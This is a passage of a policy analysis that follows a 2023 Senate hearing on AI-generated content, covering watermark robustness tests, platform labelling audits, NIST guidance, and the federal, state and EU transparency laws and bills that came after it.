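Krishnan warned in 2023 that watermarking would have to stay one step ahead of attempts to defeat it, and image watermarking has not. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 hidden watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, using 1,000 source images from each of two collections and processing more than 2.8 million images. Many modern watermarks withstood moderate compression, blurring and small crops, but rotating the picture by 30 degrees defeated many of them. The most damaging alteration was having another AI model redraw the picture, which replaces most of the signal with newly generated content.

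The benchmark also partly addresses the worry behind Cruz's question. HiDDeN, a 30-bit watermark from 2018, was among the weakest methods. Across all the alterations, its detector found the mark 82% of the time when the researchers allowed a false alarm on one unmarked picture in ten, but 1% of the time when they allowed only one in 100 million. Watermarks with longer messages did much better, but Abud and colleagues found none that withstood every alteration.

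In the benchmark, some watermarks that a generator builds in while making a picture survived redrawing far better than those that software adds afterwards. This gives some support to Gregory's suggestion of putting marks earlier in the process, in the training data or the model itself. He was answering Hickenlooper, who had asked about a case in which someone removed an image watermark by changing one line of open-source code. But most of the built-in methods work by arranging the random noise from which the model starts, and someone running an open model on their own computer can start from ordinary noise instead. Hidden watermarks therefore survive everyday handling fairly well but do little to stop a determined forger.

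Platforms often do not show viewers C2PA information. In 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes kept it for internal use.

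A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results were better but still uneven:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

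Part of the problem was that companies used different marks. Meta's image generator used a metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. In 2023 Gregory had told Schatz that no widely used standard worked across platforms, and the audits suggest this was still largely true.

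These were small tests by one publication, so the exact percentages may not hold for other content. But the tests were also easy, because the files came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output, and the platforms had promised to label it. Someone trying to deceive people would use a tool that adds no mark.

The detection tools that Krishnan wanted every developer to provide are also scarce. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

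### Who should be in charge

After the witnesses described what the government might do about deepfakes, Cantwell asked: "So who do you think should be in charge of this; anybody?" Gregory praised the Federal Trade Commission's work for consumers and wanted Congress to support agencies that were already doing well. He also wanted research on detection to extend beyond DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Krishnan thought Congress should take the lead by requiring watermarks and detection tools. Strayer agreed that Congress had an important role but also saw a key role for NIST, because it had a record of developing standards that people accept. Cantwell suggested looking to the National AI Advisory Committee, at least for discussion.

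The answers conflict less than they seem to, because they address different jobs, namely policing deception, writing a standard and making it compulsory. Nobody proposed an agency to check whether social media platforms read the marks and show them to users, and the 2025 and 2026 audits found many failures in those two steps.

NIST did take up the subject, but because of an executive order that President Biden signed the month after the hearing. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* page lists the task under section 4.5(a), which called for a report on authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content. Baker McKenzie's *AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* (2025) quotes the order's definition of such content, which covers information that algorithms have "significantly altered or generated". This would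 include the mayor's video if one false sentence counts as a significant alteration.

NIST released a draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) in April 2024 and the final version that November. It surveys ways to record provenance, add watermarks and detect synthetic content. The order also covered preventing AI models from producing child sexual abuse material. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, commented on the draft and welcomed its warning that "none of these techniques can be considered as comprehensive solutions", which was much the same as what the witnesses had said in 2023.

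Omaar and Strayer had wanted NIST to help with provenance standards, and the final report gave companies a common survey of the options. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* noted that the approaches in the report are voluntary. The report did not require developers to mark their output or platforms to display the marks.

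## The bills that followed

Senators who sat on the Commerce Committee in 2023 sponsored at least six bills related to the hearing's subject, and none had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025. Most of the bills are dated on or after 12 September 2023, but this is weak evidence that the hearing led to them. Senators' staff can spend months on a bill, many other people were making similar proposals that autumn, and President Biden's executive order on AI at the end of October gave sponsors another reason to act. A sponsor's statement that a witness had changed a bill would be much better evidence.

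| Bill and lead sponsors | On the day of the hearing | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Labeling Act (Schatz, Kennedy) | Introduced in July | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (Klobuchar, Hawley) | Introduced that day | Approved by the Rules Committee |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act (Moran, Warner) | Written as an amendment to the defence bill | Referred to the Homeland Security Committee |
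| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (Thune, Klobuchar) | Announced as work in progress | Approved by the Commerce Committee |
| COPIED Act (Cantwell, Blackburn) | Cantwell announced plans for a bill on deepfakes | Referred to the Commerce Committee |
| VET AI Act (Hickenlooper, Capito) | Not mentioned | Approved by the Commerce Committee |

### Labels on AI content

Schatz and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the labelling bill on 27 July 2023, before the hearing. They did not campaign for it publicly until 24 October, when Axios reported in *Schatz, Kennedy roll out AI labeling bill* (2023) that they were seeking support. Anyone who relied on the news coverage would think the bill came six weeks after the hearing.

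Schatz used the hearing to get comments on a bill he had already written. In his written questions, he asked whether information about AI origin should be permanent where technically feasible, which is nearly the wording of the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023). The bill would have required a clear notice on AI-generated images, video, audio and text. For everything except text, the file's metadata would also have had to name the tool and give the date and time. Only changes that materially altered the content's meaning would have required a label, so a retouched sky would probably not have needed one, but a false sentence in a mayor's speech would.

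Developers would have had to make customers promise not to remove the labels, and cut off those who broke the promise. That could work for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for a model that people had already downloaded, because the developer could no longer cut off access. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have enforced the bill as it enforces its rules on unfair and deceptive practices. A NIST working group would have written standards to help platforms find AI content, but the bill did not require platforms to use them.

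This was close to what Krishnan wanted, except that it did not require developers to supply a detection tool. As of May 2024, LegiScan's page for the *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023) showed no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee.

Schatz introduced a much longer version on 24 June 2026 with John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) adds several things that witnesses had asked for in 2023:

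- Developers must make sure that a tool for detecting their output is available.
- Platforms must tell users when content carries a machine-readable mark, and must not remove the mark.
- The mark does not have to contain personal information about the user.
- Platforms must make a good-faith effort against the "liar's dividend", following strategies that the FTC recommends.

Krishnan had proposed the detection tool, and Gregory had raised the last two points. The new text is therefore the part most likely to reflect the testimony, but the similarity is far from proof. Almost three years had passed, California had meanwhile enacted a law that also combined marks with detection tools, and the term "liar's dividend" had been in use since 2018. *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, a press release from Senator Curtis's office, cites the fake Pentagon explosion and scam calls that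 imitate relatives as reasons for the bill. Cantwell had used the same examples at the hearing, but they were well known, and the press release does not mention the hearing.

The bill also does less than Gregory wanted. He thought systems should never collect identifying information by default, but the bill only makes collecting it optional. The bill does require the date and time, which could help someone trace the person who made the content.

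Indicator's audits found that some platforms read provenance data without showing it to users. The platform duty would address that one failure, but it would do nothing about content that never had a mark. The bill would also ban products made and promoted for removing marks to deceive people, with an exception for good-faith researchers. The Justice Department, state attorneys general, and AI companies or platforms harmed by a violation could sue for up to $25,000 per violation, and courts could triple the award for repeat offenders. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

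### Deceptive election media

Klobuchar told the Subcommittee that she had introduced her election bill "in the last hour". According to MeriTalk, she also announced it at the Judiciary hearing that afternoon. Her co-sponsors were Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrat Chris Coons.

The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023) would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It exempts satire and news organisations that warn their audience about the material. Candidates would enforce the ban by suing for damages or an order to stop distribution. They would need "clear and convincing evidence" to win, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

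This is not really a transparency bill, because Klobuchar thought the worst fakes would confuse voters even with a label. She favoured disclaimers for other political advertisements and had already introduced the REAL Political Ads Act to require them. Gregory told her that elections were a good place to start with visible labels, provided the law protected satire. In 2024 Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, sponsored another disclaimer bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act.

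The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved the ban and the newer disclaimer bill in May 2024, each by nine votes to two. *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI* (Feiner, 2024) reported that Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, who had also attended the September hearing, objected to both bills. She said that they covered speech well beyond deepfakes, that the ban would restrict unpaid political speech for the first time in 50 years of federal campaign finance law, and that states were better placed to regulate. Klobuchar said 14 states had already enacted some form of AI labelling.

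Fischer's point about unpaid speech is serious because the ban would apply to any person, including someone who posts a fake without spending money. The knowledge and intent requirements would protect most people who share a fake by mistake, but a candidate could still file a weak lawsuit to frighten a critic.

The ban reached the Senate calendar on 15 May 2024 and went no further, although Schumer had wanted it passed before the November election. Klobuchar reintroduced it on 31 March 2025. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) page still listed it in the Rules Committee in June 2026.

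### The NIST framework in federal agencies

Moran had already drafted his proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill when he asked Espinel about it. On 2 November 2023 he and Warner introduced it as a separate bill. According to R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024), the bill would require the White House budget office to direct agencies to adopt the AI RMF. The institute rated the bill positively.

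Michael Clauser of the software company Okta, quoted by Senator Moran's office (2023), said the bill would also require the government's software vendors to follow the framework. Vendors could still ignore NIST's advice outside their federal contracts. Espinel, Krishnan and Strayer had all supported something similar, though Moran did not need them to suggest the idea. Clauser connected the bill with Biden's executive order, issued three days earlier.

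Congress Docket's page for the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored the House version and introduced a new one on 14 May 2026. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) has the earlier House bill's number, H.R. 6936, at the top. The number is direct evidence that the new bill came from the earlier one, but no comparable evidence connects any of these bills to the hearing.

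### Bills that senators promised at the hearing

Klobuchar also told the Subcommittee that she and Thune were working on a bill to make companies identify and reduce AI's risks under Commerce Department oversight. They introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. As introduced, it would have required large internet platforms to tell users when content was made by generative AI. Companies using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, credit or housing, would have had to send the department regular reports. Companies would also have had to assess the risks of a smaller group of "critical-impact" systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, and certify compliance with the department's standards. The department could have sought civil penalties.

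The version the committee later sent to the full Senate kept sections on generative AI transparency and on reports about high-impact systems. Like Espinel's plan, the bill focused on important decisions and let companies certify themselves. But Espinel wanted assessments to stay inside the company, while the bill would have required companies to send reports to a government department. Klobuchar and Thune had begun work before Espinel testified, so the testimony could at most have affected the details.

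Luján told the hearing that he was working on legislation so that people would know when they were dealing with AI, how it would use their information, and when AI had made the content they saw. He compared it to his bill to require short summaries of online terms of service, and to the "nutrition labels" for broadband that he had supported. Of the later bills, the Thune-Klobuchar act, which he co-sponsored, comes closest. It covers notices about AI-generated content but not the simple explanations he wanted of how AI systems use personal data. In October 2023 Luján also introduced the TEST AI Act, which was about facilities for testing the government's own AI systems.

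The legislation Cantwell promised took the longest. She mentioned it in her opening statement, right after praising DARPA's work on detecting AI-generated media. Later she spent several minutes on local newspapers such as The Seattle Times, which she said were losing revenue to technology companies that used their journalism. She said the Times's archive might be some of the most trustworthy material an AI developer could find, and she was ready to revisit fair use in copyright law if that was necessary to get publishers paid. Krishnan replied that developers should declare which articles they used and compensate the newspaper fairly. He also wanted research into whether chatbots sent readers to news sites or kept them away.

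In July 2024 Cantwell, Blackburn and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, or COPIED Act. It would direct NIST to develop standards for provenance, watermarks and detection. Providers of generative AI tools would have to let users attach provenance information to content, and nobody could remove it to deceive people. Developers could not train AI on content carrying this information without the owner's consent. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and content owners could sue.

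The ban on training makes provenance data useful to newspapers and musicians in a way that an ordinary label is not. It also matches Gregory's remark to Hickenlooper that creators could use C2PA to record how they wanted others to use their work. The exchange with the witnesses helps explain what the sponsors wanted, but they may have got the idea elsewhere. Cantwell had arrived at the hearing with plans for a bill and strong views on payment for news, and Blackburn represented Tennessee, which has an important music industry. The committee did not vote on the bill that year, and Blackburn and Cantwell reintroduced it in April 2025.

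### Hickenlooper's audits

The argument that the hearing had influence is strongest for Hickenlooper. In September 2023 he had told the Subcommittee that the responses to his April letter showed that NIST's framework was helping companies. On 5 February 2024 he told a conference in Boulder, Colorado, that "we cannot rely on self-reporting alone from AI companies on compliance". He wanted qualified outsiders to audit generative AI systems and verify companies' claims that they obeyed federal law. He also wanted criteria for certifying the auditors, so that companies could not just hire the cheapest one.

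Senator Hickenlooper's office, in *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024), wrote that the proposal "comes after he chaired two hearings on AI last year". These were the September hearing and an October hearing on AI and work. None of these sponsors' other announcements comes closer to crediting the September hearing, but this one says only that the proposal came after it. In the speech, Hickenlooper did not mention the hearing or its witnesses. He talked about the failure of social media companies to police themselves, a recent robocall in New Hampshire with a fake Biden voice, and sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift.

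Krishnan probably influenced Hickenlooper to some extent. Hickenlooper heard him propose independent validation, asked him in writing about the limits of companies' own testing, and then gave a speech comparing AI audits to financial ones, a comparison Krishnan had made about audits of training data. But auditing was already a common proposal, and Hickenlooper's speech mainly called for someone to check companies' claims about compliance, whereas Krishnan wanted a test of how well each high-stakes system worked before anyone used it.

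The bill that came out of the speech was weaker than both. In July 2024, Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, introduced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI (VET AI) Act. It would direct NIST to write voluntary specifications for testing AI systems and set up a committee to recommend how to certify auditors. Companies would not have to hire an auditor, so the bill had no penalty. But it would supply the standards that Krishnan's compulsory reports had lacked. It is therefore a plausible first step, and Strayer's members could accept it fairly easily.

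### Committee approval and the end of the Congress

On 31 July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved the Thune-Klobuchar bill, the VET AI Act and several other AI bills. One of these, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given NIST's new AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Its sponsors, Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn, had all spoken at the hearing. Another bill, from Cantwell and Moran, would have funded AI scholarships, which Krishnan had recommended to Young.

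The full Senate passed none of these bills before the Congress ended, so they lapsed. To revive a bill, a sponsor must reintroduce it and start the process over, as Hickenlooper did with the VET AI Act in 2025.

The bills faced several obstacles that had little to do with their merits. The election and federal agency bills belonged to other committees, so the Subcommittee had no control over them. The bills also assigned a lot of work to NIST. IDDP's *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023), a list from a George Washington University institute, warned Congress against giving "underfunded and understaffed agencies" tasks that were already under way. NIST's 2024 report on synthetic content later covered some of the topics that the first labelling bill would have given to a working group.

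Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Cruz, who had argued in 2023 for a pause before any new regulation, became chair of the Commerce Committee. This gave him much of the control over which bills the committee considered. He and Klobuchar nevertheless sponsored the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Gregory had named such images as a suitable subject for legislation, but Cruz said the bill was inspired by a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her. The act's focus on a specific harm and its exact requirements for platforms probably made it easier to pass than a general duty to disclose.

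Senators also disagreed about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Many companies wanted one national rule, and Strayer had asked in his written statement for a federal privacy law that would replace state ones. In 2025 Cruz promoted a provision in the budget bill that tied federal broadband money to a ten-year pause in state AI regulation. Blackburn led the effort to remove it, with Cantwell's support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

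This dispute makes even a modest transparency bill harder to pass. Companies have less reason to support a federal duty that adds to state duties, while senators from states with stronger laws don't want a weak federal law to replace them. The 2026 labelling bill would still let state officials bring cases under state law, so it would not give companies the single rule they want.

### Places that passed laws

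California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 resembles Krishnan's proposal for content. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. Violations can cost $5,000 a day. The law leaves out text, as Krishnan eventually did. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

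Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk systems was closer to Espinel's plan. As signed, it gave developers and deployers separate duties and required most deployers to carry out annual impact assessments. It also went further in protecting individuals. A bank that used AI to refuse a loan would have to give the applicant its reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators could not agree on revisions and postponed it to the end of June 2026.

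Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark synthetic output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter duties for art and satire. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for marking output from systems already on the market. The Commission first proposed a version of these rules in April 2021, more than two years before the Senate hearing.
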